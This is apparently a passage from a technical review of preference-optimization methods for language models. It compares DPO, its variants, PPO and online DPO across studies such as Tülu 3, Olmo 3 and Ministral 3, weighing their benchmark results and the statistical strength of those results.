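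UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can be paired in six ways. Using nearly all of these pairs increased the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, but slightly lowered scores on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. The extra pairs contain little new information because they reuse the same answers and ratings. Adding new prompts helped, probably because they do contain new information.

**Reused prompts.** The small advantage of unused prompts is hard to tell from noise. The paper's list of candidate mixes includes the same combination of sources twice, with averages of 62.3 and 61.3. One entry may be a mistake, or the amounts of data may have differed. If neither is true, two runs on the same data differed by a full point, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The thirteen entries that show their sources all scored between 60.8 and 62.3, and the best of thirteen noisy scores will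 look better than it is.

**Judges.** The choice of judge made little difference. Training on pairs rated by GPT-4o gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 57.2 for Llama 3.1 405B and 57.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, which is too close to rank the three. Llama 3.1 70B gave the lowest average, 56.6, which is 0.7 points below the highest. This fits the delta-learning result that pairs made without any ratings can work about as well as rated ones. Among the chat tests, the largest difference was on AlpacaEval, where the 70B judge's pairs led to a score of 18.6 and the other judges' pairs to scores between 20.6 and 21.5.

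The best data mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B, well outside the 0.3-point range of the SFT seeds. At 70B it won by 3.3 points, but this gain is less certain because three SFT runs of that size differed by up to 2.6 points. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the 70B model gained more because weaker models wrote most of UltraFeedback's answers. They may be right, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, judge and size, so the gain can't be credited to stronger answers alone.

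Lambert and colleagues made three sets of preference pairs, one each for maths, code and instruction-following. Only the instruction-following set improved its target skill. To make it, they had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt that had several, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original. Each pair therefore trains the model on one specific constraint. For example, if the original prompt asked for a two-sentence summary without names, the rejected answer might be a good two-sentence summary that contains a name.

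The paper doesn't explain why the maths and code pairs failed. One possible reason is that general ratings of helpfulness and truthfulness are a poor guide to whether a long solution is correct. But better labels may not be enough. In another test, a program checked about 66,000 instruction-following pairs and kept only the 26,000 whose chosen answers met the constraints. Adding the checked pairs raised the IFEval score by just one point and slightly lowered the average, and the final mix used unchecked pairs. The final mix also left out the special maths pairs, yet the 8B model's MATH score rose by 10.5 points. Preference data can therefore improve a skill without pairs designed for it.

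A comparison of datasets can also depend on training settings such as the learning rate. Lambert and colleagues trained an early 70B model on each of two data mixes, with two learning rates in common.

| 70B preference data | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mix | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Best mix | 74.4 | 71.1 |

The best mix led the other dataset by 3.2 points at the lower learning rate and trailed it by 1.6 at the higher one. These are single runs of a model whose SFT scores varied a lot between seeds, so part of the reversal may be chance. Still, a result that one dataset beats another is more convincing if it holds at more than one learning rate.

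### Does the data matter more than the algorithm?

In an experiment with the 13B Tülu 2 model, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated four ingredients of preference training: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts that PPO generates answers to.

| Ingredient changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better preference data | Up to 8% on instruction-following and truthfulness |
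| PPO instead of DPO | Up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains |
| Larger reward model | Up to 5% in maths, little elsewhere |
| Extra prompts for PPO | The smallest effect of the four |

Most of these are the largest gains that Ivison and colleagues found, so a developer should expect smaller ones. On average, PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is a small gain for a much more complicated method.

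Lambert, who worked on both projects, concluded more broadly in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that variants of the DPO loss function normally differ less than popular datasets do. A popular training library already offered seven such loss functions at the time.

Later in Tülu 3's development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO more carefully. They trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used, gave PPO the same prompts, and tried several KL penalties. PPO's best average scores were slightly below DPO's.

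PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of eight processors), while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much processor time. Lambert and colleagues had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledge that PPO might have done better with more work. This result therefore doesn't contradict the 0.7-point lead in the 2024 experiment, but it explains why they used DPO for the preference stage and kept PPO mainly for RLVR.

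### Do newer versions of DPO improve on it?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss and usually report that the new version is better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested many of them with the same code, starting models and data. The study included about 240 training runs on chat versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all using grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts, and SFT used the reference solutions.

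Li trained the 1.5B model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each. Comparing 19 of them with ordinary DPO gives 19 chances of a false positive, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of comparisons:

$$\frac{0.05}{19} \approx 0.0026$$

None of the versions beat ordinary DPO by this standard. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. ORPO, a method that adds a preference term to the SFT loss, had the highest average, 53.9%. Its $p$-value of 0.013 would be significant in a single comparison but not after the correction. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it scored much lower, at 38.2%.

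Li's data can't rule out moderate improvements from changing the loss. With five runs per version and so much variation between them, a version would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected test. The data therefore don't establish Li's conclusion that developers can safely use ordinary DPO because changes to the loss are worth only about one point. Li writes that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but ORPO led by four points and still didn't pass.

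A second set of runs compared fewer methods on more model sizes, and the ranking of the methods changed with size. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

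SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. SFT beat every preference method in the table at 1.5B and 3B but hardly improved the 7B model. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Li also used LoRA at 3B to test whether it had caused the reversal, and the ranking there stayed the same.

Much of the reversal at 7B comes from formatting, because an answer counts only if it appears in the required form. With more lenient answer extraction, the SFT model gains 3.9 points and the SimPO model loses 4.9, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Formatting also explains why the 3B starting model appears worse than the 0.5B one, since its score rises from 10.7% to 62.9% with lenient extraction. SimPO therefore seems to have improved the 7B model's formatting more than its mathematics.

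The 7B results also provide little evidence of how much scores vary by chance. Because of a software error, the program used the same data order for every seed, so repeated runs gave identical scores. Li later found the error and repeated the main runs at 1.5B and 3B, which confirmed the rankings at those sizes. The scores of two DPO runs at 3B then had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

The choice of method mattered only on the kind of problem the models had trained on. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH and on an average of three general reasoning tests. We therefore can't tell from Li's results which algorithm would work best on a broad set of preference data.

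**SimPO's settings.** Li ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. SimPO multiplies the difference in average log-probability per token by $\beta$, so the chosen answer reaches the margin only when

$$\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta} = \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5$$

The chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable on average as the rejected answer's. That will almost never happen, so SimPO would keep giving every pair nearly the same weight instead of giving more to the pairs the model ranks wrongly. In one of the Tülu 3 runs, $\beta$ was 2 and $\gamma$ was 1, which requires a ratio of only about 1.6. Li's settings may explain why SimPO did so badly at 1.5B, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the same settings gave the best score at 7B.

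*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on broader data. It trains the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model, after SFT, on about 209,000 of the model's original preference pairs. It runs each method three times and reports averages over 11 tests of maths, reasoning, code and knowledge.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 39.9 |
| KTO | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 40.6 |
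| IPO | 40.7 |
| DPO | 41.0 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.3 |
| GAW-PO | 42.0 |

IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and TIS-DPO gives some tokens more weight than others. GAW-PO, the team's own method, reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer if lowering their probability would also make good answers less likely. For example, a wrong solution may contain several correct calculations, and ordinary DPO lowers the probability of all of them.

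The paper gives the standard deviation on each test. If the errors on different tests are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points. DPO's gain of 1.2 points over the SFT model is about six times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. DPO's lead over SimPO is only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence when comparing so many methods. GAW-PO's one-point lead over DPO appears to be real with these settings.

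Changing $\beta$ had a much larger effect than changing the method. Dutulescu and colleagues tried values from 0.2 down to 0.002. Ordinary DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost nearly all of its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell and reached 47.8 at 0.002, almost six points above its score at the usual setting of 0.1. The two methods differ by only one point at 0.1, so a comparison at that setting alone would miss DPO's collapse and most of GAW-PO's advantage. None of the 11 tests measures chat quality.

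**Where SimPO beats DPO.** The methods rank differently on chat tests. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback after SFT on UltraChat. They tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ for each method they reproduced. The next table compares their results with the others. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

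| Study | Model | Test | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Early Tülu 3 | Average of development tests | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | Average of 11 tests | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 30.7 |

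SimPO did better when an LLM judge compared answers, and mostly worse on tests with answer keys. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure the type of test is the reason, but a developer should be wary of choosing an algorithm by its chat scores alone.

Yuan and colleagues offer an explanation for SimPO's advantage. DPO's loss depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, not on which answer is now more likely. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 3 lower than for the rejected one, and training has cut the difference to 1. The model has improved by 2 but still gives the wrong answer a higher probability. With $\beta = 1$, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has already dropped from 0.50 to 0.12, so the pair now has little effect on training. Even a reference model already trained with SimPO ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's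 pairs in the wrong order.

SimPO avoids this problem because it has no reference model, but it also loses the reference model's stabilizing effect. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called HyPO. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's loss depends on $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. HyPO replaces this with

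$$\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

so the reference model counts only on pairs that it ranks correctly. In the example, the relevant difference is now −1 instead of 2, and the weight stays at 0.73.

With otherwise identical training settings, the HyPO model beat the DPO model in 55.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The full method also uses a better reference model and an extra margin, and it raised Llama 3's AlpacaEval 2 scores by an average of 8.9 points over DPO. About half of that gain remained when Yuan and colleagues removed both additions. They don't report repeating these training runs with different seeds. As with GAW-PO, the method's inventors also chose the settings for its competitors, which is a reason to wait for an independent comparison.

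### Does it help to train on the model's own answers?

On-policy data improved Tülu 3's results. Lambert and colleagues made three sets of preference pairs from the same SFT prompts. In the first, other models wrote both answers; in the second, the SFT model always wrote one of them; and the third combined the two kinds. Including the SFT model's answers gave a higher average than using only other models' answers, probably because DPO can then correct mistakes the model makes instead of lowering the probability of text it would rarely write.

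But these answers come from the model as it was before DPO, so they become less representative of its current answers as training changes it. Online DPO solves this by having the current model write new answers throughout training, as PPO does. A reward model or a program compares them, and the DPO loss trains the model on the resulting pairs.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varied how often the model that writes the answers is replaced with the latest version. Updating it at every step makes training fully online, while never updating it gives ordinary offline DPO. Offline DPO improved on the starting model, but every version with updates, even occasional ones, beat it by a wide margin. This held for problems with checkable answers and for general WildChat prompts, where a reward model scored the answers.

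Online DPO also slightly outperformed GRPO, which suggests that fresh answers matter more than the choice between these two losses. With online training, however, the model's answers to the checkable problems became extremely short unless the reference model was updated too.

In Li's experiments, online results depended heavily on the version of GRPO used. The 1.5B model's best score on GSM8K, 58.0%, came from SGRPO, an online method that calculates GRPO's loss token by token. A version that worked on whole answers reached only 39.6%, and a third version fell to 5.2%. Offline DPO scored 49.1%. SGRPO's lead over DPO is much larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.6 points for both. But SGRPO took about six times as long as SFT, which scored 54.4%.

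Mistral uses online DPO in its small open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO. It gives no figures for this comparison, so readers can't judge how large the gain is or whether it exceeds random variation.

During training, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. Ordinary DPO would label one answer the winner, but Mistral's version uses the probability itself. In its simplest form, such a loss is

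$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's. If $p = 0.7$, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0.85$, and training pushes the difference back down if it grows larger. With a firm label ($p = 1$), the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, however close the two answers were in quality. If the reward model can't tell the answers apart ($p = 0.5$), the loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero, so the pair doesn't teach the model to favor either answer.

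Online training also helped with endless repetition, which small models sometimes fall into and offline pairs may never contain. Mistral's training program automatically treats any answer that loops as the losing one, so the model learns to avoid its own loops. The models can also run tools while writing their training answers, which made them better at using tools.

Mistral applied the same method to the reasoning versions of these models after reinforcement learning on maths, code and other tasks. This substantially raised the 8B and 14B models' scores on chat tests. The 3B model didn't improve significantly on public tests, though it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

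Another experiment in the report suggests that some of the benefit of preference optimization can pass from a teacher model to its student through SFT. During SFT, the small models learned to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher, Mistral Medium 3. A teacher that had gone through preference optimization always produced a substantially better student than one that had only gone through SFT, and the student kept this advantage after its own preference stage. Measuring only what that stage adds to the student may therefore understate the effect of preference optimization, because the student's SFT data already reflect the teacher's preference training.

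**An exception in Danish.** *CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the gain held. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. The paper attributes the difference to the reward model. Offline DPO uses its scores once, to label a fixed set of answers. Online DPO keeps training towards higher scores, so the model can learn to exploit the reward model's biases.

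The use of a separate reward model can't be the whole explanation, because online DPO worked well with one in both *Ministral 3* and the WildChat experiment. The reward model used for Danish may have been less reliable. The gap is also under one point, much smaller than the differences between good and bad settings in Tülu 3.

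## When is the stage worth running?

Preference optimization adds little when the preference pairs only repeat what the SFT labels contain, or when the SFT model already solves nearly every problem. It adds more when SFT has left clear weaknesses and the two answers in each pair differ a lot in quality. In the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, DPO raised the average score on 16 tests by about 2 points in the reasoning versions and by 8 to 11 points in the versions that answer directly. When the institute ran reinforcement learning from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints of a reasoning model, starting from the DPO checkpoint produced the better final model.

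### Small models and right-or-wrong labels

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They had about 283,000 labelled examples for training and 40,430 for development. For DPO, they used the right label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

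| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The best combination beat SFT alone by 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 examples. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best checkpoint using the same examples they report results on, so the difference could easily be chance. DPO alone came within half a point of SFT alone, which is more surprising because skipping SFT had left Zephyr barely usable as a chat model.

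The two losses are almost the same on this task. Let $m$ be the model's score for the right label minus its score for the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the right label is $\sigma(m)$, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is $m$ itself. In the form that Feng and Yang give, which leaves out the reference model, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

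When there are only two labels, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization push the same number in the same direction, and at $\beta = 1$ they would be identical. Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which only spreads the training more evenly over easy and hard examples. The rejected label adds no information, because knowing the right label already tells you the wrong one. A rejected chat answer does add information, because it is one of a vast number of possible bad answers and can't be inferred from the chosen one.

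Adding labels helped far more than DPO did. In a separate comparison of SFT runs, accuracy rose from 78.7% with 2,830 labeled examples to 83.9% with 28,300 and 88.7% with the full set. Training all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA added about 2 points.

The same model also learned to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines, with 131 poems for training. The chosen answer was Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected one was the model's. Feng and Yang scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original. DPO gained 0.19 points with 97 pairs and 0.28 points with 65 pairs from poems that SFT had not used. Neither gain exceeds the standard deviation between random samples from a single SFT model, which was 0.28.

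A third set had 325 pairs but still only 65 prompts, and none of the DPO checkpoints trained on it beat the SFT model. Tülu 3 also gained nothing from making extra pairs out of the same prompts. The data and the 12 development sonnets include too few poems to show much about what DPO would do for a writer's model with thousands of examples.

### Solving new problems or solving the same ones reliably

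A task with checkable answers lets us ask whether DPO teaches a model to solve more problems or to fail less often on those it can already solve. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, and makes four independent attempts. Then

$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^4, \qquad P(\text{all four correct}) = p^4$$

If training raises $p$ from 0.7 to 0.95, the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts rises only from 99.2% to almost 100%, while the chance that all four are correct rises from 24% to 81%. The model has not solved anything new, but a user who asks only once will notice that it is right more often.

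In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities. They trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to solve problems with the help of Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true at once. The model translates a problem into formal statements, runs Z3, reads the result, corrects its translation if necessary and answers. A larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, supplied the training attempts. SFT used attempts that reached the right answer backed by a meaningful check. DPO paired these with attempts that failed, or that reached the right answer with only a weak check.

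The test set had 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. The table gives percentages before training, after SFT and after DPO.

| Model | Average attempt correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6 → 96.0 → 97.0 | 97.0 → 99.5 → 99.8 | 64.1 → 89.2 → 91.7 |
| 9B | 94.8 → 97.2 → 97.7 | 99.4 → 99.7 → 99.8 | 85.8 → 92.3 → 93.4 |
| 27B | 99.1 → 98.9 → 99.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 → 100.0 | 97.7 → 97.1 → 98.6 |

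At 4B, the SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 of the problems at least once in four attempts. DPO alone solved 25 more, SFT alone solved 8 more, and neither solved the remaining 8. If the two models were equally good, the 33 problems on which they differ would split this unevenly less than 1% of the time, so DPO probably added a few solutions. But the net gain is 17 problems, while the number solved on all four attempts rose by about 180. DPO mainly made the model more consistent, and SFT had already produced most of that consistency. The size of DPO's gain in consistency also depends on how the scores are averaged. The all-four score rises by 2.5 points when averaged over problems, but by 0.8 when Ganguly and colleagues average over benchmarks.

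More SFT could have made the model just as consistent. Ganguly and colleagues compared DPO with continued SFT that used the same amount of computation, testing both on five harder benchmarks with 200 problems each.

| 4B model | Average attempt correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |

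Continued SFT matched DPO on the all-four score, so the gain in consistency doesn't depend on preference comparisons. The model trained with continued SFT solved slightly fewer problems overall, perhaps because it used its most common approaches more often and lost some that occasionally worked, but a gap of one or two points on 1,000 problems is weak evidence.

DPO may have helped more with the quality of the checking, which the pairs were built to teach. It raised the rate of correct answers backed by a meaningful check by 3.6 to 5.0 points over SFT, and cut the text written per attempt by 4 to 14%. More SFT might be enough for a developer who needs only correct answers, but one who needs answers that others can verify has a better reason to run DPO.

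The 27B model had little room to improve, because it already solved 97.7% of the problems on all four attempts before any training. SFT slightly lowered that figure and DPO then raised it above its starting point, but a harder test would better show whether DPO is worth running on a model this strong.

### When SFT has damaged the model

SFT on a specialised subject can weaken a model's general abilities, and DPO sometimes repairs part of the damage. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried to turn Meta's Llama 3.2 3B into an expert in statistics. They started some runs from the base model and others from Meta's chat version, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They ran DPO for two passes over about 4,800 preference pairs, half on statistics and half on maths.

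The table shows scores before SFT, after SFT and after DPO. The statistics test has 287 multiple-choice questions from practice exams for AP Statistics, an introductory college-level course taught in American high schools. The version numbers refer to different mixtures of SFT data and settings.

| Starting model and training | GSM8K | AP Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Base, after extra training on statistics texts | 29.5 → 33.9 → 27.9 | 26.1 → 26.1 → 26.5 |
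| Base, as above plus general instructions | 26.7 → 36.5 → 27.0 | 25.8 → 25.8 → 26.1 |
| Chat model, SFT version 2 | 64.4 → 58.5 → 57.9 | 37.6 → 39.7 → 40.1 |
| Chat model, SFT version 3.3 | 64.4 → 53.6 → 57.2 | 37.6 → 41.5 → 41.5 |
| Chat model, SFT version 3.4 | 64.4 → 54.6 → 59.0 | 37.6 → 41.1 → 41.5 |

In the pipeline that started from the base model, DPO erased all of SFT's gains on GSM8K. Zeng and Huang think the model followed instructions too poorly to learn from comparisons. This explanation doesn't fit their second pipeline very well, where the model had already trained on 115,000 general instructions but DPO lowered its score even more. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a small amount of SFT was enough to make preference training work on this kind of problem, so the cause may be the preference pairs or the DPO settings.

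Among the versions built from the chat model, DPO recovered about a third of the lost GSM8K points in version 3.3 and nearly half in version 3.4. It recovered none in version 2, which had lost fewer. Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO restores general abilities without giving up expertise, but the best DPO model was still 5.4 points below the original chat model. Half of the DPO data was maths pairs, which could also explain the recovery, since they addressed the skill that had declined.

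A developer can instead limit the damage that SFT does. One SFT run made a single pass over a smaller mixture and scored 58.2 on GSM8K without DPO, although it answered eight fewer statistics questions correctly than the best DPO model. That DPO model answered 11 more correctly than Meta's chat model. The statistics test is too short for a developer to be confident that either the gain in statistics or the difference between the two approaches is real.

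### Before a later reinforcement learning stage

Many developers now use RLVR after SFT, so a preference stage between them is worth running only if it improves on going straight from SFT to RLVR. When Lambert and colleagues tested this for Tülu 3, RLVR reached the same training reward from the SFT checkpoint as from the DPO checkpoint, but the run from SFT moved further from its starting model. The resulting models could still differ in quality, because the reward covers only the problems used in the RLVR stage.

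*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after every stage for the Think (reasoning) and Instruct models at two sizes. Each table cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

| Test | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
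| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
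| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |
| **Average change on 16 tests** | +2.2, then +2.8 | +2.1, then +1.6 | +7.8, then +4.6 | +11.1, then +5.9 |

The last row covers all 16 of the report's tests of maths, reasoning, code, instruction-following, knowledge and chat, but not safety or tool use. In both Instruct models, DPO added more than reinforcement learning did. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gains from DPO are still 6.9 and 10.0 points, so that test isn't the main reason.

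The Instruct models' gains in maths probably don't reflect new mathematical ability. The 7B Instruct model began as the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which solved 57.6% of the AIME problems. More SFT on short answers cut that to 7.2%, and DPO raised it to 20.4%. Ettinger and colleagues point out that scores on AIME and MATH rise when a model writes more, so DPO may have helped largely by getting the model to show more of its working.

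DPO hardly changed PopQA scores in most of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, but it raised them by about 4 to 5 points in all four models here. These four were tested differently. They could reason before answering, and the grading looked for the right answer anywhere in the reply, which favors longer replies. Reinforcement learning then lowered PopQA scores in all four. Safety scores fell after DPO in all seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, but in only one of these four.

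Dutulescu and colleagues got a much smaller gain from DPO on the same 7B Instruct SFT checkpoint, only 1.2 points. They had kept only the English pairs with a single exchange and no more than 2,048 tokens, about 80% of the total, and this filtering may have removed many long worked solutions. The tests and training settings also differed, so we can't attribute the difference to one cause. Still, a large gain in a developer's report doesn't guarantee a similar gain elsewhere.

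Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the advantage survives RLVR by running 1,000 steps of it on the 7B Think model from both starting points and comparing the average scores on ten tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

The DPO model led the SFT model by 2.6 points before RLVR and by 2.2 points afterwards. RLVR added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so the DPO model finished higher because of its earlier lead. This comparison doesn't match what Ettinger and colleagues write elsewhere in their report, that reinforcement learning yields greater improvements after DPO. About a third of the final gap comes from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions and the noisiest of the tests, and each figure is from a single run.

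The DPO model's advantage lasted longest where RLVR had the least influence. On a maths test that RLVR directly targeted, the SFT and DPO models ended at about the same level, which agrees with the Tülu 3 result. The SFT model nearly caught up on AIME 2025, but the DPO model stayed ahead throughout on AlpacaEval.

A better starting point can also give reinforcement learning more to work with. For each problem, Olmo 3's algorithm compares every attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average of the group:

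$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

$A_i$ is how strongly training reinforces attempt $i$, and $G$ is the number of attempts. If all of them fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. With a 10% chance, 57% do. On AIME problems, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to find a correct answer even when each had 32 attempts. So DPO did more there than make existing solutions more reliable, unlike in Sequent-Prover, where the SFT model could already solve almost everything.

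DPO helped the Think model only because of the contrast between the answers in each pair. Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers, and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered an early checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

For the Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues first modernized the older recipe by using stronger models to write the answers and a stronger judge to rate them. The average score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 they got from OLMo 2's preference data. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, so the model could learn little from the difference between chosen and rejected ones. Ensuring that weaker models also wrote answers raised the average to 56.3, and choosing the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Adding pairs from the large and small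 Qwen models raised it to 60.4, although most of that gain came from one test, BBH.

**Choosing a checkpoint.** The DPO model with the highest scores isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between the two answers in their chat pairs to 100 tokens. This made the model's replies shorter and lowered its maths scores, but after reinforcement learning it did better than a model without the limit, and training was steadier. They suggest that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens that each attempt was allowed at 7B.

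### Who still uses a separate preference stage?

Most open reasoning models up to late 2025 skipped preference optimization. OpenThinker3 and s1, for example, were trained with only SFT. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 was an exception, trained with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the omission to a common view that preference training helps models match people's tastes rather than reason better. They designed Olmo 3 partly to challenge that view.

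Olmo 3 also moved some of the preference training into the reinforcement learning stage. Programs check the answers to maths, code and instruction-following prompts, while a language model scores the answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 1. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instruction-following, IFEval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. Including the chat prompts prevented most of that drop.

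The protection wasn't complete. The institute later extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but the longer run erased DPO's entire gain in chat quality, returning the AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to its post-SFT level of 69.1.

Mistral also gave preference optimization its own stage in the Ministral 3 models, released in December 2025, and ran it after reinforcement learning in the reasoning versions. The loss in Olmo 3.1 favors that order because a final preference stage can repair the model's chat answers. But that stage could also undo some of the gains from reinforcement learning, so finding the better order requires testing both.

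### How to decide

A developer should first sample the SFT model several times on each of a few hundred realistic prompts, because a single attempt can't show whether the model lacks a skill or uses it unreliably.

| What the SFT model does | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Fails on every attempt | Better example answers, or more of them |
| Succeeds on some attempts, and a program can check them | RLVR, or more SFT on the successful attempts, with DPO as a rival |
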